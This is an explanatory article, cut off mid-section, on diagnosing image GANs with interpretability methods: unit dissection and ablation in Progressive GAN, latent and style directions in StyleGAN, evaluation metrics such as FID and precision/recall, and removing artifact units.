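# Using interpretability to diagnose image GANs: internal representation, artifacts, architecture effects and training failures

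## What an image GAN is and what there is to diagnose

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of images to produce new ones of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real, meaning that it comes from the training collection and not from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side forcing the other to improve.

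Both networks train on one quantity, $V$. The discriminator's training pushes it up and the generator's training pushes it down:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $G$ is the generator and $D$ the discriminator. A real image $x$ is drawn from $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution of the training data. A latent code $z$ is drawn at random from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and $G(z)$ is the image generated from it. $D(x)$ and $D(G(z))$ are the discriminator's outputs for the real and the generated image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws. $V$ reaches its maximum of 0 when the discriminator is always right and always certain. If the discriminator outputs ½ for every image, $V$ is −log 4, about −1.39.

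Each round of training updates the discriminator on a small batch of real and generated images, then updates the generator. The generator never receives a real image. It learns only from a gradient, a direction in which to change its weights, computed backward from the discriminator's output through the generated pixels. Early in training this gradient can almost vanish, because the discriminator confidently rejects the first crude images. $D(G(z))$ is then near 0, where the second term of the formula is nearly flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point and much stronger gradients at the start.

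They also proved that, with unlimited capacity, the generator does best by reproducing the training distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator's best output is ½ everywhere. Actual networks do not meet the conditions of that proof. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimization models, notes that with neural networks the game is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical guarantees of global convergence do not apply. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under certain assumptions and with separate learning rates for the two networks, training converges to a local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by a small change of its own. This is a weaker guarantee, because a local equilibrium may be far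 from the ideal one. A trained GAN can therefore have many kinds of faults, and the loss gives little indication of what they are.

### From latent code to pixels

Progressive GAN, a model from NVIDIA, is a convenient example for following one image through a generator. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras et al., 2017) lists the shape of every layer in the version that makes faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A layer is one step of the computation, with its own learned weights. The first layer turns the 512 numbers of the latent code into 512 grids of 4 by 4 numbers. Each grid is a feature map, and the part of the layer that produces it is a channel.

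The next layer is a convolution. To compute one number in a new feature map, it takes the 3-by-3 neighbourhood around the same position in all 512 incoming maps, multiplies those 4,608 numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. A function then leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Each of the 512 outgoing channels has its own weights, which makes about 2.4 million for the layer. A channel uses the same weights at every position in the grid, so it responds to a pattern wherever the pattern occurs.

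The network then doubles the grid to 8 by 8 by copying each number into a 2-by-2 block, and applies two more convolutions. Eight doublings in all take the grid from 4 by 4 to 1024 by 1024. The layers keep 512 feature maps up to 32 by 32 and then halve the number at each doubling, down to 16. A last convolution combines those 16 maps into three, which hold the red, green and blue values of the pixels.

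*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls one channel of a layer a unit. A unit includes the channel's whole feature map, while some later papers use "neuron" to mean one channel at a single grid position. An 8-by-8 layer in the face generator therefore has 512 units and 32,768 neurons.

The feature maps at any layer of this network hold everything the remaining layers will use to finish the picture. If the finished picture contains a door, the feature maps halfway through already contain all the information needed to draw it. Bau and colleagues therefore take the presence of that information as given and ask how the layer encodes it, in particular whether the door depends mainly on a few units.

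Progressive GAN is named for its training schedule. Both networks start with images of 4 by 4 pixels. After the discriminator has processed 800,000 real images at that size, layers for the next resolution are added to both networks. These layers are faded in over another 800,000 images, and the networks then train on 800,000 more before the process repeats at the next resolution. The older layers keep learning throughout. The networks learn the broad structure of the images before the fine detail, and Karras and colleagues found that this made training more stable and often two to six times faster.

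*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) came from the same laboratory a year later and introduced StyleGAN, which changes how the latent code enters the generator. Generation starts from a 4-by-4 block of learned numbers that is the same for every image. A separate eight-layer network converts the random latent code into a second code, also of 512 numbers, which sets the "style" of every convolutional layer. After each convolution, the generator normalizes each feature map to zero mean and unit variance, then multiplies and shifts it by amounts computed from the second code. Fresh random noise at each layer supplies incidental detail such as the placement of single hairs. The styles of different layers separate coarse features from fine ones fairly well. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles of the coarsest layers from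 one face to another, they transferred the pose and the shape of the face, while copying the styles of the finest layers mostly transferred the colour scheme. Diagnosis has to account for the fact that the later layers of a StyleGAN no longer depend only on the earlier feature maps, since the code and the noise also reach them directly.

### Four questions and how to answer them

By 2018 GANs often produced images that people could not tell from photographs, but researchers had little understanding of how. Bau and colleagues opened *GAN Dissection* by asking how a GAN represents the visual world internally, what causes artifacts (visible defects that real images do not have), and how the choice of architecture affects what a GAN learns. On the first question, the generator might contain variables for objects that people recognize, such as trees and doors, or it might produce them only as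 patterns of pixels, with nothing inside the network that corresponds to them.

A fourth question is why training fails, as it often did. When Heusel and colleagues trained an early convolutional GAN on celebrity faces and on bedrooms with one learning rate for both networks, every run eventually diverged. Karras and colleagues observed in their Progressive GAN work that collapses tend to unfold over about a dozen batches. In their account, the discriminator overshoots, the gradients become exaggerated, and the signals in both networks escalate together. A finished generator retains little trace of a collapse, so diagnosing one requires measurements made during training.

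For all four questions, some answers rest on stronger evidence than others. The weakest evidence is a correlation inside the network, such as a unit that is active wherever the finished image shows a tree. This correlation is useful to know, but the unit may contribute nothing to the tree and could instead be responding to the grass that usually lies underneath.

To test this with an intervention, the researcher runs the generator twice on the same latent code, once unmodified and once with the unit forced to zero (ablation) or to a high value (insertion), and compares the images. If the trees disappear when the unit is set to zero, the unit affects trees in that network. The test doesn't explain why the unit acquired this role in training. The forced value may also be unlike anything the later layers received during training, in which case part of the change in the image is a by-product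 of the forcing.

To confirm that part of a GAN's design causes a defect, researchers have to change that part, train a new network and check whether the defect reappears. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the revised model StyleGAN2, did this for blob-shaped artifacts that it traced to StyleGAN's normalization step. The blobs disappeared completely when the step was removed. Retraining takes a lot of compute, however, and scores vary even within a training run. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reports that StyleGAN's score on the standard quality measure moved by up to 14 percent in either direction between consecutive training iterations. A slightly better score after a redesign is therefore poor evidence about a cause, and much weaker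 than the complete disappearance of a specific defect.

### What the usual scores measure

That standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017. It compares two sets of images, not two single ones. One runs the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the activations of a late layer, the features, for each image. For each set one then computes the mean of the features and their covariance, which captures how much they vary and which of them vary together. Treating both sets as Gaussian distributions gives the distance

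$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance for the real images, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those for the generated ones, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and 0 means that the two sets agree in mean and covariance. For a sense of scale, on the face photographs that Karras and colleagues collected for StyleGAN, a Progressive GAN scored 8.04 and the full StyleGAN 4.40.

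In its favour, FID rose steadily when Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur or distortion to real images. But it mixes image quality with variety. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compares two GANs trained on handwritten digits, with FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced realistic digits but left out some of the ten, while the other seemed to produce all ten but drew them badly. Sajjadi and colleagues proposed measuring quality and variety separately, as precision and recall, and plotting the trade-off as a curve. Precision is, roughly, the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall is the share of the real variety that the generator can reproduce.

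The version of precision and recall now in common use comes from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. They compute features for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images with another classifier, VGG-16, and draw a sphere around each real image's feature vector, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the real images. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall reverses the roles of the two sets and is the fraction of real images that fall inside spheres around the generated images. They used this measure to distinguish two StyleGAN setups with nearly equal FID, one that produced good images with limited variety and another that produced more varied images, nearly all of them poor. Researchers have since proposed further variants, and *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes,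 Simon and Rabin, 2024) brings most of them into a single framework that also accounts for their known pitfalls.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two individual images look. It feeds both through VGG-16 and takes a weighted difference of the activations, with weights fitted to agree with human judgements of similarity. Researchers use it to check how much an intervention changes an image. Perceptual path length is the average LPIPS distance between images generated from very slightly different latent codes, scaled by the size of the step between the codes. A low value means the image changes smoothly as the code changes.

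Even FID, precision and recall together can miss differences in quality that any viewer would notice. The StyleGAN2 paper compares two cat generators with the same FID (8.53) and nearly the same precision (0.64 and 0.62) and recall (0.28 and 0.29), yet the second produces cat-shaped objects more often. Their perceptual path lengths do differ, at 924 for the first and 387 for the second. Karras and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the classifiers used to compute the scores, because networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely heavily on texture, while people attend to shape. A misshapen animal with convincing fur would then worsen a generator's scores only slightly.

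The scores can also change when the generator has not. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that FID depends on the software that resizes the images and on JPEG compression. If the training images were JPEG files, saving the generated images as JPEGs too can improve the score.

So a single number is a poor guide to what is wrong with an image. Quite different faults can produce the same FID, some visible faults barely affect it, and it can't show which layer or unit is responsible. Perceptual path length identifies the better cat generator but not the cause of the problems in the worse one. Bau and colleagues state that looking inside a GAN does not replace FID, which estimates how realistic the output is as a whole. Several of the studies that looked inside GANs used FID afterwards to check whether a repair had helped.

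### GANs in 2026

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, and autoregressive models, which predict an image piece by piece, have overtaken GANs in image generation. Research on GANs remains active because they are fast, needing only one pass through the generator to make an image. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) notes that researchers had shown that diffusion and autoregressive models improve reliably with size, but had hardly examined whether GANs do. The paper's GANs, built from transformers instead of convolutions, improved as they grew.

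*Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The best one-step diffusion-type model in its comparison scored 1.72. The best multi-step models still did better. The top diffusion model scored 1.13, running its network 500 times per image, and the top autoregressive model scored 1.24, running its network 100 times.

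## Units that stand for objects in Progressive GAN

Progressive GAN trained a separate generator for each of several scene types in LSUN, a large collection of photographs, and Bau and colleagues dissected these generators. The scene types include churches, kitchens, bedrooms, living rooms and conference rooms. Each generator has 15 convolutional layers and produces images of 256 by 256 pixels. Much of the work concerns the fourth layer, which has 512 units. Each unit produces an 8-by-8 grid of activations, so one grid position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the image.

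If the image shows a tree, the layer's feature maps must encode the tree, but all 512 units might contribute a little to every object. Bau and colleagues looked for a small set of units that the tree mainly depends on. They first used dissection, which measures whether a unit is active where an object appears. They then used intervention, which forces units on or off and measures whether the object appears or disappears.

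### Measuring the overlap between a unit and an object

Generated images come without labels, so dissection needs a segmentation network to mark which pixels show a tree, a table or a window. The network Bau and colleagues used was trained on labelled photographs of scenes and can recognize 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They added labels for the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object class to catch units that specialize in parts.

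To score a unit against a class, one enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels where it exceeds a threshold. These pixels are the unit's active region, $A_u$. The segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to class $c$, the region $S_c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together, with both areas averaged over many latent codes $z$:

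$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cup S_c|}$$

Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels of an image, the segmentation network marks 300 pixels as tree, and 130 pixels are in both regions. Together the regions cover 200 + 300 − 130 = 370 pixels, so the IoU is 130/370, or about 0.35. IoU ranges from 0, when the regions don't overlap, to 1, when they coincide.

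The result depends on the threshold. If it is too low, the unit counts as active almost everywhere, and if it is too high, the active region shrinks to a few spots. For each unit and class, Bau and colleagues choose the threshold that makes the active region most informative about the class. They find it on a separate set of images by maximizing the mutual information between the active region and the region the class occupies, divided by their joint entropy.

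They count a unit as matching a class if its IoU is above 0.05 and the two regions agree on more than 75 percent of all pixels. Chance overlap alone can produce an IoU above 0.05. If the image in the example had 1,000 pixels, a unit active on 200 pixels scattered at random would share about 60 of them with the tree, for an IoU of 60/440, or 0.14. But it would agree with the segmentation on only 62 percent of the pixels and so fail the second condition, while the unit in the example agrees on 76 percent and passes. For rare objects such as doors, a unit that is hardly ever active agrees with the segmentation on nearly every pixel, so the IoU condition is needed to rule out units that don't match.

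### Switching units off and on

Bau and colleagues test whether the matching units also affect the object by ablating or inserting a set of them. To insert units, they set each one to a constant, which for doors is the unit's mean activation where the generator normally produces doors. Each inserted value is therefore typical of the object, but the combination of these values with the new surroundings may be atypical.

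The average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on a class $c$ compares the two interventions:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after insertion, $x_a$ is the image after ablation, and $s_c$ indicates whether the segmentation network finds class $c$ at a given pixel. The averages are over images and positions. Suppose trees cover 10 percent of the pixels normally, 16 percent after insertion and 4 percent after ablation. The difference between insertion and ablation is 12 percentage points. Dividing this by the normal 10 percent gives 1.2, which allows comparison between rare and common classes.

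Objects tend to depend on several units, but there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit $u$ a coefficient $\alpha_u$ that sets how strongly the intervention affects it, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full intervention). Ablation multiplies the unit's activation by $1 - \alpha_u$, and insertion moves the activation the fraction $\alpha_u$ of the way towards the constant. For a unit with an activation of 4, a constant of 10 and a coefficient of 0.9, ablation gives 0.4 and insertion gives 9.4.

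The search then minimizes

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

by gradient descent, where $\lambda$ sets the price of turning the dials up. The first term rewards a large causal effect and the second keeps down the dials of units that add little. Each dial starts in proportion to the unit's IoU with the class, with the best-matching unit at 1. Since most positions in a church image could never hold a door, the search samples positions where there is a door already or where forcing all the units on would produce one. At the end Bau and colleagues keep the 20 highest dials and set the others to zero, so that they can compare objects and generators on equal terms.

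### Tables, trees and doors

In the dining-room generator, one unit of the third layer matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and amount of clutter, so the unit does not respond to one fixed pattern of pixels. A unit in the living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In the same layers, 31 of 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 match sofas. The matched classes also suit the scene. The kitchen generator has units for stoves and for the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator has separate units for a person's head and body.

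The number of such units varies by layer. In the living-room generator, the first convolutional layer has almost none, apart from two units that tend to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 match objects and their parts, and from layer 10 on the units match materials, edges and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) updated the method and found a similar pattern in a kitchen generator. Object and part units were most varied in the fifth layer, with 19 units specific to objects and 41 to parts. In an image classifier dissected for comparison, most object units were in the last convolutional layers rather than the middle ones. This may be because the classifier works from picture to label, while the generator works in the opposite direction, from random code to picture.

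All of this evidence is correlational, but ablations show that some of the units also have a causal effect on the images. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units for people in the conference-room generator, most of the people disappeared from 1,000 random images. Switching off 20 units for curtains or 20 for windows likewise removed most of those objects. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser when their units were switched off, but rarely disappeared. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Units of GANs*, a short version of the study, that "not every object has a simple causal encoding". Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes they only shrank or became fewer, or something similar, such as a painting, took their place.

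Bau and colleagues conjecture that some objects are hard to remove because the generator never had to learn scenes without them. A conference room always has chairs, for example, and building codes require a window in a bedroom. A simpler explanation also fits. Objects that matter a lot to a scene may occupy more units, so switching off a fixed set of 20 would leave the rest working. Ablating larger sets could separate the two explanations by showing whether the chairs disappear before the rest of the room degrades.

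In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in the fourth layer of the church generator by their IoU with trees, instead of optimizing how strongly to ablate each unit. Ablating the top 20 units removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels in 10,000 images and left the buildings unchanged. So a few units account for about half the trees, and the rest must come from other parts of the layer.

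After the ablation, walls and windows appeared where a tree had stood in front of a church. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. That may be right, but the layers after the fourth run again on the altered feature maps, so they could be filling the gap with plausible walls and windows that they never computed in the original run. To settle this, one would need to measure whether the original feature maps at the tree's location already contain the particular windows that appear after the ablation.

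Bau and colleagues inserted doors into generated images by setting 20 door units to the same fixed values each time, at a single position of the 8-by-8 grid. The doors that appeared still varied in size, orientation, material and style to fit the building. The team also built GANpaint, an application in which each brush (door, tree, dome, grass) switches a set of 20 units on or off under the user's cursor.

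In most places no door appears. Doors are easy to add to a building, especially where there is already a window, and almost impossible to add to a tree or the sky. To trace the signal, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed every later layer, relative to each channel's usual level of activity. The change grows from layer to layer, peaks at the twelfth, and by the end is larger on buildings than in trees and sky. The later layers thus process the same signal differently depending on what surrounds it. Bau and colleagues say they do not know how this suppression works. Studying the units of a single layer cannot explain it, because it happens between layers.

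### Counting units to compare architectures

Dissection counts matched units, so researchers can use it to compare generators. Bau and colleagues applied it to three versions of Progressive GAN that differ in two components. Minibatch statistics give the discriminator an extra number that measures how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect a generator whose images are all alike. Pixelwise normalization rescales the activation vector at each grid position to a standard length after every convolution in the generator.

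Adding minibatch statistics increased the number of object, part and material classes with a matching unit by more than 40 percent. Then adding pixelwise normalization increased the number of units that match a class by 19 percent. The images also became more realistic with each addition, by a standard measure of image statistics.

The first result makes sense because a discriminator that can detect a lack of variety will push the generator to produce more kinds of content. But the comparison uses only one trained network per version, so it doesn't show how much the counts would vary between copies of the same version trained from different random starts. A difference of 19 percent could be partly due to chance.

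The counts also depend on image quality, because the segmentation network learned from photographs and makes mistakes on distorted pictures. In an older bedroom GAN with poorer images, Bau and colleagues found units labeled as sky, ground and buildings. These labels largely disappeared when they excluded units whose most activating images had a poor FID (55 or higher). A generator that makes better images will therefore tend to get more reliable labels, even if its internal organization is no different.

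Bau and colleagues found that the number of matched units and classes, and the average IoU, also rise as a single bedroom generator trains. The counts therefore increase with quality within one network as well as between versions, and the two components may have raised them by making training work better. Bau and colleagues say the method is not designed to compare the quality of GANs. The counts describe what is inside each version, but they don't explain why one version generates better rooms. That would require an ablation showing that the additional units improve the images, and the comparison doesn't include one.

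### How far to trust the labels

Dissection can only identify concepts that the segmentation network has classes for, so a unit without a label may still have a clear role. One unit in the living-room generator, for example, is consistently active on the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some images. People see this pattern at once, but the segmentation network has no class for such bars, so dissection gives the unit no confident label.

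Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the images that most activate each of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator, with the active regions highlighted. The workers wrote 3,728 short descriptions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions shared a word such as "sofa" or "fireplace". Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these 201 units. Its label matched the workers' word for 104 units, and most of the other labels were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second group of workers judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

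Dissection does well on units that people find clear. People did not agree on a word for the other 311 units, about 60 percent of the layer. Some of these units may contribute to several things at once, or to something that has no ordinary name.

The workers rejected five labels, but it isn't obvious whether the workers or the labels were wrong. Workers called one unit "sofa" after looking at its 20 most activating images, which mostly highlight sofas. Dissection labeled it "ceiling" because, over a larger sample of 1,000 images, the unit was active on ceilings more often. Both labels are correct for the images they were based on, so it is doubtful that the unit has a single meaning.

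The segmentation network is itself inaccurate. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues report that its mean IoU against human labels is 23.4 percent for objects, 28.8 percent for parts and 54.2 percent for materials. When a table unit has an IoU of 0.34 with the network's output, some of the mismatch may be the network's error. This makes fine rankings of units by IoU less reliable. It matters less for the ablations, which compare the same network's segmentations before and after a change, although an intervention that distorts the image could also cause segmentation errors.

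The same paper tests how exclusive a unit's role is. In the kitchen generator, the peak activation of one window unit predicts with 78.2 percent accuracy whether the image will have a large window, on a sample where half the images do. The unit never activates for many images with large windows, so other units can evidently draw windows too.

### Single units or directions across many units

At each position of the grid, a layer's activations are a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space where each unit is one axis. The generator might encode trees along a single axis, but it could also encode them along a direction that combines many units.

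In a layer with only two units, A and B, the amount of tree might be 0.6A + 0.8B and the amount of grass 0.8A − 0.6B. When A is 3 and B is 4, tree is 5 and grass is 0. Setting B to zero reduces tree to 1.8 and raises grass to 2.4. This ablation correctly shows that B affects trees, but it doesn't reveal that tree and grass are each a weighted sum of both units, and it adds grass as a side effect. Removing the tree without changing the grass requires subtracting the component along the tree direction, which changes both units.

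*Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the method for image classifiers, tested whether concepts align with individual units. If concepts lay along arbitrary directions, rotating the whole representation space would leave about as many interpretable units as before. In the fifth layer of the classifier AlexNet, a rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80 percent, although it destroyed no information. Concepts in that network therefore align with individual units more than with arbitrary directions. This does not hold for every architecture. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the experiment on a more recent classifier, ConvNeXt, and inside the residual blocks of another, ResNet-50, and found that the share of interpretable units tended to rise after rotation. Both tests used classifiers, so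 they do not establish whether concepts align with individual units in a generator.

#### Directions in the latent code

There is a clear case for studying directions in a GAN's latent code rather than individual axes. The code is drawn from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so its 512 axes have no special status before training. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) searched for directions that control facial attributes, using a method they call InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN and had a classifier score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the faces with the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores and fitted the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of latent codes. The attribute's direction is perpendicular to this boundary.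 Adding a multiple of it to any latent code changes the attribute, for example by making the face older or turning the head.

The boundaries correctly classified 95.6 to 100 percent of held-out faces with extreme scores, and 75.3 to 90.3 percent of all faces. The result for all faces is the fairer test, though some of the errors come from ambiguous faces, on which the classifier is also unreliable.

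The directions for age, gender and eyeglasses were not independent. The cosine between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide, was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. Making a face older therefore also tended to make it male. Shen and colleagues corrected this by removing the gender component from the age direction, $n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\,n_2$, after which faces aged without changing gender. They attribute the overlap in part to the training photographs, in which old men wear glasses more often than other people.

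In StyleGAN, the correction failed on the second code, which sets the styles. The age direction in that code already included eyeglasses but was nearly perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract, which shows that perpendicular directions don't necessarily have separate effects.

InterFaceGAN finds only attributes for which someone has a classifier. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) needs no labels. It samples many of StyleGAN's second codes and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. In all the models it examined, the first 20 components contained the large changes in layout and viewpoint. In StyleGAN2, 100 of the 512 components were enough to describe an image's overall appearance.

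GANSpace compared its principal components with random directions. When the first eight components of a cat image were held fixed and the other 504 were randomized, the pose stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions instead preserved almost nothing. The components therefore capture something about how the generator organizes its images, but a person still has to inspect each one to decide what it does, and many change several things at once. One of the largest components for faces mixes head rotation with gender, and becomes a purer rotation only when applied to the first three layers alone. Similarly, making a car look sportier also changes the background to an open road. A 2026 study of vision-language models, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, rejected GANSpace's directions because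 "many remain entangled" and used labelled controls for a diffusion model instead.

These results are more compatible with GAN Dissection than they first seem. GAN Dissection found almost no object units in the first layer, next to the latent code, and many in the middle layers. A generator could well have directions at its input and turn them into units in later layers. The directions also mostly concern properties of the whole picture, such as age or viewpoint, while the units concern objects at a particular place.

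#### Single channels again, in StyleGAN2

Evidence that single channels can correspond to single attributes came from StyleGAN2, whose generator multiplies each channel by its own style value. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) tested whether these values are better controls than the two latent codes they are computed from. Wu and colleagues used classifiers to label the attributes of half a million generated faces, then scored each set of values from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each value relates to at most one attribute. The original latent code scored 0.31, the second code 0.54 and the style values 0.75.

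In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 style values that act on feature maps consistently affected one region of the image, such as the hair or the mouth. Separate values control whether the ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. For 16 of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues found at least one value that controlled the attribute by itself. They found none for the other ten, which include "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones" and which they describe as typically entangled. They compared methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick, and for these three attributes, changing a single style value altered the rest of the face less than using the directions of InterFaceGAN or GANSpace did.

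This partly restores the case for interpreting single channels, although the result depends on the data. In the bedroom generator, only 421 of 5,376 values (7.8 percent) had a consistently local effect, compared with 30.9 percent for faces. The training faces are aligned, so a region such as the mouth is always in about the same place, while a bed can appear anywhere in the image. The architecture may also matter, because StyleGAN2 is designed to control every channel separately and Progressive GAN is not.

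#### A direct comparison

The first author of GAN Dissection later compared units with a direction on the same task. The StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes adds text that resembles the watermarks of stock photographs. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, marked this text in ten images, found the 60 units that correlate with it most, and tried to remove it in two ways. One was to zero the best 30 or all 60 of the units. The other was a rank-one update, a change to the weights of one layer that alters its response to a single direction of the incoming features. They counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

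| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to distort the churches, while the update changed the main content of the images very little. The model evidently represents this kind of text more as a direction than as a set of units. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because an optimization fitted the update to the task, while zeroing can only turn a unit off completely. The update also relied on the older method, because its target was an image from which zeroing 30 units had removed the watermark.

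In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues changed the rule linking windows to reflections in a Progressive GAN that generates kitchens. Normally, forcing window units on adds windows and also produces reflections on shiny tabletops. After a change along one direction in one layer, adding windows made the reflections weaker instead.

#### The same dispute in diffusion models

Recent research mostly leaves the choice of unit open. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for testing explanations of network components, uses "unit" for a single neuron, a channel, a combination of neurons or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. It is now a popular tool for diffusion models, and in effect it searches for directions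 as specific as Bau and colleagues hoped single units would be.

The old difficulties persist in diffusion models. According to *CASL* (2026), a high activation often reflects a mixture of correlated attributes, and sparse autoencoders for images struggle to produce directions that each stand for one concept. *CASL* therefore adds supervision to align directions with chosen concepts, then shifts the activations along each direction to check the effect. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) warns that such interpretations risk being subjective without theoretical guarantees. It proves that, if each concept depends directly on only a few others and some further conditions hold, a model's learned variables must correspond one to one to the true ones. Whether a given diffusion model meets these conditions is an empirical question.

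Finding the right direction in a dictionary is a separate problem because the directions are unlabeled. *D-Scope* (2026) retrieves them by matching visual evidence, without needing a written description of each feature, and provides a benchmark for whether the retrieved directions change the image as intended. Connections between layers are still harder to analyze. *DifFRACT* (2026) points out that a link between two sparse-autoencoder features on either side of a nonlinear layer can differ from input to input, so researchers have to estimate it again each time. Bau and colleagues left open in 2018 how the later layers of a church generator suppress a door in the sky, which is a question about such links.

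## Switching off the units that draw artifacts

Ablating a few units can remove trees from a church scene, so ablating others might remove artifacts. Bau and colleagues tried this in *GAN Dissection*. The segmentation network has no class for artifacts, so they could not use dissection to find the units that draw them and looked for those units by eye. Other researchers have since tried to automate the search and make the repair less destructive.

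### Picking units by eye

Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 images and, for each of the 512 units in the fourth layer, looked at the ten that activated the unit most. In about ten minutes, they found 20 units whose images had noticeable artifacts. When they set all 20 to zero, the artifacts disappeared from their example images and the rest of each picture stayed the same.

The test compared 10,000 generated images that strongly activate the 20 artifact units with 50,000 real images. Ablating those units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units gave 43.17. Crowd workers also made 20,000 judgements comparing modified images with the originals. They preferred the modified image 72.4 percent of the time when the artifact units were ablated, and 49.9 percent of the time, about chance, when random units were ablated.

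In the short version of the study, Bau and colleagues describe the test in the same way but report different figures. The FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and workers preferred 79.0 percent of the repaired images. They don't explain the difference, but the relative improvement in FID is similar, at 39 percent in the short version and 37 percent in the other.

Bau and colleagues also write that this simple change beats state-of-the-art GANs. Their numbers don't support that, because they come from images selected for activating faulty units. If only a small share of the generator's output activates those units strongly, the FID of a random sample might hardly change.

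### Scoring units by FID

The manual search relies on one team's judgement of what looks wrong. To automate the search, Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 images, selected the 10,000 that activated each unit most, and computed the FID of these against 50,000 real images. A unit that is active mainly on distorted images gets a high FID. Most units had a low FID, and a few had a noticeably higher one.

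A unit can also have a high FID without drawing artifacts. For example, the images that most activate a tree unit contain far more trees than the average photograph, which raises the FID even if every tree is perfect. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues found a likely case in the sixth layer of a church generator, where the unit with the fifth-highest FID was most active on images that looked natural.

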